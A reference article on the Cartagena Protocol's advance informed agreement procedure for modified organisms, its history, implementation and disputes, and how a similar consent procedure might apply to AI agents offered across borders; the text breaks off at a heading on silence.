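# The Cartagena Protocol's advance informed agreement as a model for AI that crosses borders

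## What does the Cartagena Protocol require before a modified organism crosses a border?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. It was adopted in January 2000 and came into force in 2003. Its central procedure is advance informed agreement (AIA). A country's government receives notice and information before the first shipment of a modified organism for release into the country's environment, such as seed for planting, and then decides whether to let the organism in. It may refuse even if scientists do not yet know how much harm the organism could do. The procedure grew out of a long dispute over crops, and proposals for governing AI have since borrowed parts of it.

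### How the treaty came about

The Cartagena Protocol is a separate treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the Rio de Janeiro conference on environment and development in June 1992. Only members of the Convention can join the Protocol. The Convention's negotiators disagreed about whether the world needed any common rules on modified organisms. They settled on Article 19(3), which requires members to consider the need for a protocol and names advance informed agreement (AIA) as something to include in it.

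*An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) describes the drafting that followed. A working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. After the fifth meeting, it had 43 draft articles. Fifteen were entirely in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed, and another 650 brackets surrounded words and phrases elsewhere.

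The sixth meeting, in Cartagena, Colombia, was meant to finish the negotiations. Its chair, Veit Koester of Denmark, put forward a text with no brackets and with his own compromises on the open points. Governments could not agree on it and suspended the talks. After informal meetings in Vienna and Montreal, more than thirty ministers took part in a last round in Montreal. The governments adopted the Protocol, still named after Cartagena, at five in the morning on 29 January 2000.

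The exporters' bloc, the Miami Group, consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Argentina, Canada and the United States had 99% of the world's area of modified crops in 1998. *Advance Informed Agreement* (Gupta 2001) describes a dispute between exporters who wanted predictable trade and importers who wanted discretion. The Miami Group wanted import decisions to rest on scientific risk assessment alone and to fit the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union also wanted room for precaution. Most developing countries, negotiating as the Like-Minded Group, wanted room for precaution and the right to weigh social and economic effects, such as farmers' growing dependence on foreign companies for seed. Exporters feared that precaution would become a pretext for protectionism, and an American delegate told Gupta that the best-known formula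 for it was "so wide-open that you can drive a truck through it".

### What the procedure covers

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, defines a living modified organism (LMO) in Article 3 as any living organism that has a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Viruses and sterile organisms count as living organisms, but refined oil from modified soya is not an LMO because it contains nothing alive.

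The Protocol covers every LMO that may harm biological diversity, "taking also into account risks to human health", a recurring phrase whose meaning the negotiators never settled. But Article 7 limits AIA to the first intentional movement of an LMO into a member state (a "Party"), and only when the LMO is meant to be introduced into the environment there. The meaning of "first" is a little unclear. Mackenzie and colleagues think the plain reading is the first import from any country, but they grant that the treaty's definitions could support a new procedure for each additional exporting country.

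The Protocol's rules on movement do not cover medicines for humans if another international agreement or organisation deals with them (Article 5). Organisms in transit, and organisms bound for contained use in a laboratory or similar facility, are exempt from AIA but not from the rest of the Protocol (Article 6), and the state concerned may still regulate them under its own law. The contained-use exemption leaves a gap because an exporter has no duty to check that an organism sent to a laboratory stays in one. The Parties can also jointly exempt organisms that they judge unlikely to do harm, and a single state can waive or simplify the procedure for its own imports (Article 13).

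The most contentious exclusion concerned commodities, meaning LMOs for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. Exporters argued that grain for eating posed no threat to biodiversity and that AIA would burden the grain trade with delay and cost. Developing countries replied that grain spills in transport, and that people plant it. The disagreement nearly prevented the treaty's adoption, and it led to a lighter procedure for commodities in Article 11. A Party that approves such a crop for domestic use must, within fifteen days, post the decision and information about the crop on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's online exchange for laws, decisions and risk assessments. Nobody has to notify each importing country, so the importing state must watch the Clearing-House and apply its own law, which may well require prior approval. A developing country without such a law can declare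 on the Clearing-House that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment and within 270 days. The cargo's papers must state that it "may contain" LMOs and that they are not intended for release into the environment.

A sack of modified maize falls under advance informed agreement if it is shipped as seed, and under the commodity procedure if it is shipped as animal feed, even if the kernels are identical.

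### One shipment of seed, from day 0 to day 270

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A wants to sell farmers in country B maize that carries a gene for an insect-killing toxin. Both countries are Parties to the Protocol, and nobody has shipped this maize to B before.

On day 0, B's competent national authority, the office that administers the Protocol there, receives a written notification. Article 8 requires A's government to send it or to make the company do so, and whichever sends it is the "notifier". The notification must contain the fifteen items listed in Annex I, including the identity of the maize, the biology of the parent plant and of the organism that supplied the gene, a description of the modification, the habitats where the plant might persist, the quantity, the intended use and an existing risk assessment. It must also give the legal status of the maize in A (with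 the reasons for any ban) and the outcome of any notifications to other states. A's law must require the information to be accurate. The company may mark some of it as confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or any emergency plans (Article 21).

B has until day 90 to acknowledge receipt in writing (Article 9). In the acknowledgement, B gives the date of receipt, confirms whether the papers look complete, and states whether it will follow the Protocol's decision procedure or its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Within the same ninety days, B must also choose whether the shipment has to wait for written consent or may go ahead after at least ninety days without it (Article 10(2)). Suppose B replies on day 60 and insists on written consent.

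The next step is a risk assessment. Article 15 makes B responsible for ensuring that one takes place, but B may require the company to carry it out and the notifier to pay for it. Under Annex III, assessors identify new traits of the maize that could do harm, estimate how likely the harm is where the maize will grow and how bad it would be, and combine these estimates into an overall judgement of risk. They then advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They compare the risk with that posed by unmodified maize in the same surroundings, and they assess each case individually. For this maize, they would probably look at whether pollen can carry the gene into other plants and whether the toxin kills insects other than pests.

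B's decision is due by day 270, counted from day 0 and not from the acknowledgement. Article 10(3) allows four kinds of answer:

- approval, with or without conditions;
- prohibition;
- a request for more information;
- an extension of the deadline by a stated period.

Only approval or prohibition ends the procedure. If B requests more information, the days it spends waiting don't count toward its deadline. For example, if B asks for pollen data on day 150 and the company takes forty days to supply them, the deadline moves from day 270 to day 310. Any extension must have a definite length, but the treaty sets no maximum. B must give reasons for any answer except unconditional approval, and must post its decision on the Clearing-House, where other governments can read it.

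Suppose B approves on day 270, on condition that farmers leave a buffer strip around each field. The approval must also specify how it applies to later shipments of the same maize. Those shipments do not go through AIA again, although B can still require a new risk assessment (Article 12(4)).

If B never answers, its silence does not imply consent at either deadline (Articles 9(4) and 10(5)). Silence can count as approval only if B chose that arrangement at the start. The rule protects governments that lack the staff to respond in time, but Mackenzie and colleagues do not regard its effect as fully settled. B would be in breach for failing to answer, and no article expressly obliges A to hold the seed back. On the other hand, under the commodity procedure silence does not imply consent "or refusal". Article 10 omits "or refusal", which suggests that silence there might count as a refusal.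 Mackenzie and colleagues advise importing states to require explicit consent in their national law.

Under Article 12, B may change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information about harm, and then has thirty days to inform earlier notifiers and the Clearing-House, with reasons. The company or A's government can request a review if circumstances have changed or new technical information has appeared, and B must reply within ninety days. Negotiators discussed letting exporters demand a review on the ground that the original decision lacked a scientific basis, but left that out, so the review is not an appeal.

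### Consent when the hazard is in dispute

AIA descends from prior informed consent, an older procedure for asking a state's permission before a dangerous shipment. The Basel Convention uses it for hazardous waste, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 uses it for chemicals and pesticides. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a chemical is listed after governments have banned or severely restricted it to protect health or the environment. Each importing state then declares whether it will accept that chemical, so the substance has already been judged hazardous when the state is asked for consent.

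Gupta says the main difference from the older procedures for waste and chemicals was that the existence and nature of the hazard from modified organisms were in dispute. The name also came out of this dispute. In the 1992 negotiations, the United States insisted on "advance informed agreement" because "prior informed consent" would have linked modified organisms with toxic substances.

Without a list, each importing state must decide for itself whether each organism poses a hazard, so much depends on which grounds for refusal are legitimate. Article 15 requires risk assessments to be "scientifically sound", but that standard leaves more room for disagreement than exporters hoped. Gupta gives the example of "substantial equivalence", the principle that assessors should judge a modified food against its conventional counterpart. Expert panels of two United Nations agencies endorsed it, while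 critics writing in *Nature* in 1999 called it pseudo-scientific.

An assessment may leave scientific uncertainty about the extent of an organism's potential adverse effects. Under Article 10(6), this uncertainty "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision, as appropriate, to avoid or minimise those effects. The article permits such a decision but does not require it, so the state may also approve the import. Article 10(6) is looser than Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Protocol cites in its objective, because it is not limited to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" or to cost-effective measures.

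Commentators disagree about how much room the article gives states to be cautious. Gupta points to the word "extent". On a narrow reading, a state would need scientific evidence that a harmful effect exists, and could then be cautious only about its size. WTO rules already allowed roughly that much. Mackenzie and colleagues read the article more broadly and apply it even where there is too little information for a risk assessment. The text seems to favour them somewhat, since it refers to "potential" effects, and under Annex III a lack of knowledge should not be taken as a sign of any particular level of risk, or of no risk. But a refusal on these grounds could still be challenged at the WTO, whose dispute procedure is binding. The Protocol's preamble does little to resolve such a conflict, since it states both that the Protocol does not change states' existing obligations and that it does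 not rank below other treaties.

Developing countries got less than they wanted on social and economic effects. Article 26 lets a state consider these effects only if they arise from an organism's impact on biological diversity, and only in ways consistent with the state's other international obligations. A state could consider the loss of wild plants that a local community lives on, but not dependence on a foreign seed company without damage to biodiversity. Tewolde Berhan Egziabher of Ethiopia, the developing countries' lead negotiator, called the draft article useless because the reference to other obligations in effect put free trade first.

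### Accidental crossings and states outside the treaty

AIA can only work where somebody plans a shipment. Pollen, fish and insects also cross borders unaided, and Article 17 deals with these crossings through a duty to warn. When a Party knows of a release on its territory that may lead to an unintentional crossing, and significant harm to biodiversity in another state is likely, it must notify the states at risk and the Clearing-House as soon as it knows. The notice should cover the quantity and traits of the organism, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible effects and ways to manage them. The Party must also consult the states at risk immediately so that they can respond. It owes these duties even to states outside the Protocol. The weak point is that the duties depend on what a government knows. Mackenzie and colleagues expect disagreement over when a government knew,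 and wonder whether a poor country with little monitoring should be held to the same standard as a rich one.

Article 24 governs trade with non-Parties and requires only that it be consistent with the Protocol's objective. The Basel Convention is much stricter: it forbids trade in hazardous waste with non-Parties unless a separate agreement sets an equivalent standard. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a Party may buy modified seed from a non-Party and may use its own law to require the exporter to follow AIA or a similar procedure. The exporter's government, however, has no duty under the Protocol to notify anyone or to ensure that the exporter's information is accurate. The strength of the procedure therefore depends on the importing state's own legislation, which mattered a good deal once major exporters stayed outside the treaty.

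## What happened when states put the procedure into practice?

By 2024 the Protocol had 173 Parties, including the European Union, but Uruguay was the only one of the six members of the Miami Group, which had negotiated for the exporters, to have joined. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed the Protocol but did not ratify it, and Australia never signed. The United States cannot join because it has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity.

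Some large exporters are Parties, though, including Paraguay and Brazil, which rivals the United States in soya. China, India and South Africa, which all grow modified crops, are Parties too. The Protocol's meetings therefore include governments with modified crops to sell, and these governments have had a growing influence on what the Parties decide.

### How much passes through the procedure

Most trade in modified crops is in grain, mainly soya and maize, which falls under the commodity procedure, so AIA covers only a small share of the trade by tonnage. But tonnage understates AIA's importance, because one approval of a seed can lead to years of planting over a large area.

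The official reviews of the Protocol contain little information about how states have used AIA. Article 35 requires the Parties to evaluate the treaty's effectiveness at least every five years. The first review, in 2008, found too little experience to judge, according to a later note of the Convention on Biological Diversity. For the fourth, which the Parties concluded in 2022, the Convention's Secretariat used national reports from governments as a primary source, so much of the evidence is self-reported.

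The fifth review took place in 2026. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out its indicators, which include the percentage of Parties with implementing measures, the percentage with qualified staff, and the percentage of posted decisions that come with a risk assessment. None counts approvals and refusals under AIA or the commodity procedure, and none measures how often importing states met the 270-day deadline or what share of trade either procedure covers.

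Even the compliance indicator is indirect, because it reuses the data on whether a Party has implementing measures, posts the required information and submits its national report on time. A government could apparently do well on all three while leaving an exporter's notification unanswered. The reviews are therefore better evidence about whether countries have built the offices that AIA needs than about whether AIA works.

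### Laws, staff and laboratories

The fourth review had an encouraging result on staffing. In their concluding decision, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Parties noted that almost all of them had permanent biosafety staff. This is a modest standard, since a permanent official may have no training in risk assessment and no budget to commission one. The fifth review covers whether Parties have adequate biosafety funding from their national budgets, but there is no earlier figure to compare the answers with.

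Other decisions from the same 2022 meeting suggest that some countries had not taken much more basic steps, nineteen years after the Protocol came into force. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023) records that the Parties reminded one another to designate a competent national authority and to post a contact point for warnings about accidental crossings. They also asked for money to help Barbados, Kyrgyzstan, Morocco and Oman, which had drawn up plans to come into compliance, and for a survey of why states failed to pass the necessary laws or to report on time.

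The review concluded in 2022 drew on the Parties' fourth national reports. Two years later, Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea still had not submitted theirs. In a decision published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Parties issued all three a caution, which carries no penalty, and encouraged them to ask the Protocol's Compliance Committee for help.

Detection is a separate problem, because a customs officer can't tell modified maize from ordinary maize by looking at it. A laboratory needs a test for the particular modification, and usually a certified sample to check the test against. Without these, a country that has refused an organism has to trust the shipping papers. The fifth review tracks whether Parties have access to such samples, again with no baseline from the previous round. A shortage of laboratories also weakens the commodity procedure, because when cargo papers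 say only "may contain", the importing state has to find out which organisms the cargo contains.

### The WTO case over Europe's delays

In the best-known legal dispute over approvals of modified crops, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that the European Communities, as the EU was then called there, had stopped approving these crops. Europe had not repealed its approval law. But in June 1999 several member states had announced that they would block new approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place, and applications then stalled at various stages.

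The panel's reports in the case, known as *EC–Biotech*, were adopted in November 2006. The panel found that Europe had in practice kept up a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. Europe argued that the science was uncertain and still developing. The panel accepted that a government may take the time it needs for a proper assessment, and that a cautious government may refuse a product or attach conditions, but it did not accept that uncertainty by itself excuses a failure to finish the assessment.

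The complainants also won their challenge to nine bans that six member states had imposed on products already approved at European level. Europe's own scientific committees had assessed those products, so the panel held that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. It also held that the bans were not based on one. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe.

Europe had asked the panel to read the WTO agreements in light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the law of treaties, an interpreter must take account of other international rules that apply "in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. Since the United States, Canada and Argentina had not ratified the Protocol, the panel did not have to consider it. It added that it could use other treaties as evidence of what words ordinarily mean, but saw no need to do so here. On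 this reading, hardly any environmental treaty could affect a WTO case, because few bind every WTO member. An exporting country could also keep the Protocol out of its own trade disputes by not joining.

The case did not settle whether WTO law would allow a refusal under AIA, because the moratorium came before the Protocol took effect in September 2003 and the dispute was about unfinished approvals. It does suggest a risk for importing states. Since the Protocol puts no limit on extensions, a state that kept extending its deadline might comply with the Protocol and still breach WTO law. A reasoned refusal based on a risk assessment looks safer than a long silence, but it is harder for the governments with the fewest staff to produce.

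### Softer rules from 2022 to 2026

Risk assessment methods were developed for crops on land, but biotechnology has since expanded to fish, algae, microbes and insects. One new technique, the engineered gene drive, biases inheritance so that a trait can spread through a wild population, for instance to suppress mosquitoes that carry malaria. Animals modified this way can cross a border without anyone shipping them.

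The Parties have responded with a small amount of voluntary guidance, although they could amend Annex III, the Protocol's binding rules for risk assessment. In 2018 they set up a process for choosing topics. In 2022 they commissioned guidance on gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes, but declined to commission any on modified fish. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), they "welcomed" the finished text but did not adopt it. *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024) reports that civil society groups thought even this text was not precautionary enough and questioned whether some of those involved had conflicts of interest.

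At the same 2024 meeting, the Compliance Committee asked the Parties to consider gene-edited plants. Some editing techniques alter a plant's DNA without inserting any from another species, and governments disagree about whether the result is a "living modified organism". If it is not, AIA does not apply. EU members and large crop exporters held very different positions, and the Parties agreed only to collect information about national laws.

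The parent Convention moved in a similar direction. In 2018 its members agreed that synthetic biology, a loose term for the newer and more ambitious kinds of genetic engineering, needed regular monitoring. An expert group identified five priorities, including vaccines that spread by themselves through wildlife. In 2024 the members only "noted" the group's work, dropped the monitoring and turned to a plan to build countries' capacity to use the technology. Third World Network, a civil society organisation that campaigns for precaution, attributes the change largely to countries that grow and export modified organisms. The Convention's main plan to 2030, adopted in 2022, does not mention precaution.

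A 2024 decision on genetic data was similarly loose. It set up the Cali Fund, through which companies that profit from such data are meant to share the benefits. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) gives the rates as 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. These rates are indicative, and the decision invites governments to encourage payment but does not oblige them to.

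It may be too early to call this a retreat. Binding environmental law often begins with voluntary texts. For example, the Convention's members agreed on non-binding guidelines for sharing the benefits of genetic resources in 2002 and a treaty on the same subject in 2010. The decisions on genetic data might also become binding, since governments have at least agreed to continue that work. This seems less likely for biosafety, because some governments are trying to stop the work itself. The coalition behind the Protocol has also changed. In the 1990s most developing countries had little biotechnology of their own and saw mainly the risks of importing it. Brazil, China and India now have large industries, the African Union is interested in higher yields, and the EU has moved towards exempting some gene-edited crops from its own rules.

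*Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025) describes preparatory talks in Panama City in October 2025. Parties had asked for guidance on at least a dozen topics (list compiled for the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025), and an expert group had cut these to seven, including fish, algae and microorganisms. Many governments from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe wanted to go ahead with the guidance, but Panama, Brazil and New Zealand did not. Brazil feared that more guidance would create trade barriers. Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia preferred to put the effort into training and resources, so the split did not simply follow the old divide between exporters and importers. The resulting draft, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, allowed for at most two new voluntary documents, and that sentence was still in brackets, meaning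 that governments had not yet agreed to it.

The Parties took up the draft in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. By the middle of the conference, they had adopted eight decisions under the Protocol. According to *Первая неделя COP17*, a report by the Armenian news site Hetq, these mostly concerned practical application, with the Parties urging one another to report on time, update the Clearing-House and get better at detecting modified organisms. The CBD Secretariat's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists risk assessment of modified organisms among the subjects of negotiated decisions but does not mention whether the Parties commissioned new guidance.

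### Good or harm?

Stuart Smyth, a Canadian agricultural economist, and his co-authors object that the Protocol bases scrutiny on the technique used to make an organism, whatever risk the product poses. It covers a plant with one well-understood inserted gene, but not crops with random mutations produced by radiation or chemicals, which breeders have long used. Canadian law instead bases scrutiny on whether a plant has a novel trait, however the breeder produced it. Smyth and his co-authors argue that the Protocol's approach adds cost and delay without improving safety, and keeps useful crops from reaching farmers.

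The critics are right about the trigger, which is written into the treaty's definition. Their claim about lost innovation is harder to establish. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that a decade's delay in approving Golden Rice, a rice modified to supply vitamin A, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. If the estimate is roughly right, delay can do great harm. But India's rules on modified organisms date from 1989, before the Protocol existed, so the figure measures the harm from delay in general and can't simply be attributed to AIA. Brazil's experience also counts against the critics' claim, since it became one of the world's largest growers of modified crops while a Party to the Protocol.

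The Protocol's defenders, mainly civil society groups and importing states, value it for the legal right to know what is coming and to refuse it. Guatemala and Mexico, where farmers first domesticated maize and still grow many traditional varieties, have more to lose from stray genes than a country that buys all its seed. At the Panama talks, both pressed for special advice on such places. Lim argues that without further guidance, poorer countries will be ill-equipped to assess organisms that may spread uncontrollably. The repeated requests for guidance are fair evidence that many governments value the right but find it hard to use. The requests do not show that AIA has prevented damage, and the official reviews do not measure whether it has.

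Neither supporters nor critics of the procedure have a comparison case that shows what would have happened without it. Some states refused modified organisms before the Protocol took effect. Europe stalled its approvals from 1999, and Zambia rejected American food aid containing modified maize during a food shortage in 2002. Some importing states would probably have written strict laws anyway, while others may have done so only because the Protocol required it. Comparing Parties with non-Parties doesn't help much, since the best-known non-Parties are big exporters with their own reasons for lenient rules. If a modified crop has done no damage in a country that assessed it first, the assessment may have worked or the crop may have been harmless anyway. Critics have the same trouble showing that the procedure held back innovation, because a seed company that expects a refusal may never send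 a notification, and the Clearing-House has no record of crops that nobody submits.

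## What has been proposed for AI, and how would a consent procedure run?

No published proposal for AI seems to use advance informed agreement (AIA) or prior informed consent, the older procedure for waste and chemicals. Several proposals borrow other parts of the Protocol or of similar treaties, such as import conditions, precaution, and the form of a general convention with detailed protocols added later. None includes a step in which a receiving country's government is notified about a particular AI system and then decides whether to let it in.

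One reason may be that most writing on international AI institutions doesn't cover procedure. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) write that their earlier review of such proposals found seven models of institution, and that most of the proposals lacked a detailed analysis of treaty design. Existing law offers little to build on either. The only binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its risk assessment rules cover AI systems in general, so according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the countries that signed it took on no duty aimed at the capabilities of general-purpose models.

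### The nearest proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan that looks most like a border control. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or products. To be certified, a country would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. The standards might require licences for AI companies, for large data centres and for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and avoiding it would take political effort.

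The plan is modelled on aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can bar all the airlines of a country that falls short. Like AIA, the plan works through the importing country's own law and stops a product before it enters, but the importing government never examines the product. If country A holds a certificate, country B has no procedure for judging a particular company's system from A. If A loses its certificate, B shuts out even A's safest products. Aviation does leave room for individual judgement. Trager and colleagues mention that Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai. A similar power over AI would come closer to AIA, although Britain was reacting to a disaster, not a notification.

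The plan also addresses the staff shortage that has troubled the Protocol. The new organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, and the government would only have to impose penalties. However, this service covers companies in the government's own jurisdiction, so a poor country with no AI industry, which mainly needs help judging foreign products, would benefit less.

Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, looks at individual models and discusses the Protocol directly. Llerena compares eleven treaties and credits the Protocol with safety measures and expert involvement, but not with an ability to change quickly. The studies of treaty effectiveness used in the comparison had no result for the Protocol, which is consistent with the gap in the official reviews. Llerena suggests the Protocol's clearing-house and scientific advisory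 body as possible models, but would prefer a permanent body like the World Health Organization because the Protocol's advisers meet only occasionally.

For the central control, though, Llerena draws on CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. Each country would ban certain high-risk models by default and require a licence to train or release them. A national scientific authority would estimate the likely harm, and a separate management authority would decide whether to grant the licence and whether other countries need to be notified. CITES uses import permits as well as export permits, so Llerena could easily have added an import licence for AI, but the proposal licenses only training and release.

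*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from precaution that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. It cites the Protocol, along with agreements on climate, the sea and chemicals, as evidence that states widely accept precaution. The Protocol supports a right to act better than a duty, since Article 10(6) is only permissive and sets no standard for how the exporting state regulates its own industry. The argument also needs precaution to bind states outside the treaties that contain it, which the World Trade Organization panel in *EC–Biotech* regarded as an open question in 2006.

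Druzin and colleagues concede that the strongest version of precaution, under which whoever wants to do something risky must first prove it safe, does not yet have enough international support. AIA partly takes this approach, since the exporter supplies the evidence, may have to pay for the assessment and cannot treat the importer's silence as consent. If they are right, governments would have to negotiate such a procedure for AI, because general international law would not supply it.

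Villalobos and Maas suggest that states first agree on a framework convention with broad commitments and then fill in the details through protocols, as the Cartagena Protocol did for the biodiversity convention. They build on a 2024 discussion paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which proposes a framework convention on global AI challenges with a protocol on public safety and security risks. Neither design centres on an importing state's consent. Villalobos and Maas come closest with an economic incentive, suggesting that the convention could make access to other countries' markets depend on meeting international standards for due diligence or risk management.

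In their chapter, Villalobos and Maas cite the Cartagena Protocol as an example of delay because it took effect ten years after its parent convention. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect four months after its own. To avoid a long wait, they would put binding rules into an AI convention itself wherever states agree, and have it list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. That list could include an advance informed agreement protocol. States would then have to negotiate one, whereas the biodiversity convention only required them to consider it.

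José Jaime Villalobos co-wrote two of these works and gave Llerena feedback on a third, so the works' shared focus on trade conditions and treaty models is not quite independent support for the idea.

Other plans would place controls on the exporting side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries found to comply with an international agency's safeguards. This would limit who can build powerful AI, but it would give a country that only uses foreign AI no say over what reaches its citizens.

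### Entry rules in Europe and release approval in the United States

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, must go through a conformity assessment before they go on the market, which the provider can often carry out itself. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider does not have to wait for permission, but the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

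So the EU gets notice and sets the terms, but it does not decide whether to admit each general-purpose model before entry. Companies gain some certainty, because they can read the rules in advance and no official can hold up a launch by asking for one more study. However, this approach gives weaker protection against a hazard that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. It also relies on the size of the European market. A company will probably rewrite its safety procedures to keep its European customers, but might skip a small country that made the same demands.

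In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it as one of three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. This is closer to AIA than the European rules are in one respect, since a government decides on a particular model and the developer has to wait. But the decision would belong to the developer's own government. Other countries would benefit if the American regulator blocked a dangerous model, but they could not ask about risks specific to them or refuse a model it had approved.

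The two approaches could operate together, as similar controls already do under the Protocol. A country that develops a modified crop decides under its own law whether farmers may grow it, and the importing country decides again for its own fields. For AI, the importing country's decision is mostly missing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades jurisdictions on their AI rules, includes an indicator for whether "compliance review or market-access arrangements" cover AI services from abroad. A country could apparently meet this indicator with standing rules like Europe's, without deciding on any individual system.

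### A consent procedure for one AI agent

The procedure below is this reference's own reconstruction, which applies the steps of AIA to an AI system. Where part of it comes from a published proposal, the author is named.

Suppose a company in country A sells an AI agent, a system that acts with little step-by-step direction. The agent does bookkeeping for small businesses. It logs into their bank and tax accounts, pays invoices and files returns. It is a hosted model, so it runs on the company's computers in A and customers use it over the internet. The company now wants customers in country B. Both countries have joined an imagined AI protocol.

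#### Trigger

Nothing is shipped to B, so the drafters must choose an event to treat as the first shipment. The company's decision to open the service to customers in B, for instance by accepting businesses registered there, works better than the first use by anyone in B. The company controls the date it opens the service and can wait for an answer before doing so, but it may not know where a user is.

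The drafters must also decide which systems need consent. A definition based on technique, like the Protocol's, would cover many harmless products. Llerena recommends sorting systems into risk tiers by how they are made, what people use them for and what they can do, and letting governments amend the tiers. One possible rule would require consent for agents that can spend money or change official records without a person approving each step, if the underlying model has had more than a set amount of training. A version of the same model that only answers tax questions could get a lighter procedure, with a notice on a shared registry, much as the Protocol has a lighter procedure for animal feed than for seed.

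#### Notifier

The company sends the notification, and A's government must make sure that it does and penalise false statements. Notification is harder if the company rents its model from a larger developer, because the company can't describe the training or the original safety tests. The developer doesn't know about every product that others build on the model. The drafters could split the duty. The developer would file one dossier on the model, and each seller would refer to that dossier and answer for the tools and permissions the seller adds.

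#### Dossier

The bookkeeping company's file would contain:

- the name and version of the agent, the model it runs on, and the accounts and software it can operate;
- evaluations of what the agent can do and how often it exceeds its instructions, with the names of those who ran them;
- safeguards, such as spending limits, activity logs and a way to stop the agent quickly;
- past incidents, including those in other countries;
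- its legal status in A, and any refusals elsewhere.

The main choice here is how much to disclose. B needs enough detail to check the company's claims, but Trager and colleagues warn that governments may use oversight to learn the technical secrets of foreign firms. The company could withhold the model's parameters and source code but give B's testers supervised access to the running agent. The procedure could also adopt the Protocol's list of items that a notifier can't keep confidential, probably adding incident history, which a company has an obvious motive to hide.

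Drafters would also need to define "incident". If only proven losses count, the file would omit failed attempts, such as the agent trying to pay a forged invoice and the bank stopping it, while counting every error would give B's officials thousands of trivial entries to read.

#### Risk assessment and its cost

B is responsible for the assessment but may lack people who can do it. It could accept A's assessment, hire testers or use an international body. Accepting A's assessment is cheapest, but A may have an interest in its own company's sales and has not studied conditions in B. Dividing the testing between a shared body and B might help. The shared body would test the agent's general behaviour once for all countries, extending Trager and colleagues' monitoring service from a country's own companies to its imports. B would test only what differs locally, such as whether the agent understands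 B's tax forms and whether B's banks can detect a fraudulent payment.

B could charge the notifying company, as the Protocol allows. B or the shared body should then pick the testers, because a company that picks its own may look for lenient ones. Llerena suggests minimum standards for outside testers, including experience with advanced models, adequate access and resources, and a duty to pass certain results to regulators. A flat fee would burden small companies most and might leave B with products only from the largest. B could scale the fee to the company's revenue, but larger companies or the public would then have to cover the difference.

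#### Decision

B could give the same four answers as under the Protocol, and would probably rely heavily on conditional approval. For example, it could require a person to confirm any payment above a certain sum, or cap the number of customers for the first six months.

The dispute over legitimate grounds for refusal would return. If it's still unclear after the evaluations how often the agent will make costly mistakes, a clause like Article 10(6) would let B refuse or impose limits. B's government may also worry about the jobs of its bookkeepers. If the AI agreement's clause on social and economic effects were as narrow as the Protocol's, B couldn't take job losses into account unless they followed from a safety problem. Exporting countries would want a narrow clause to prevent protectionism, while many importing countries would probably want a broader one, as developing countries did in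 the 1990s. The drafters can't leave this choice to the assessors, because no safety test can show whether a country should accept the loss of an occupation.

#### Silence

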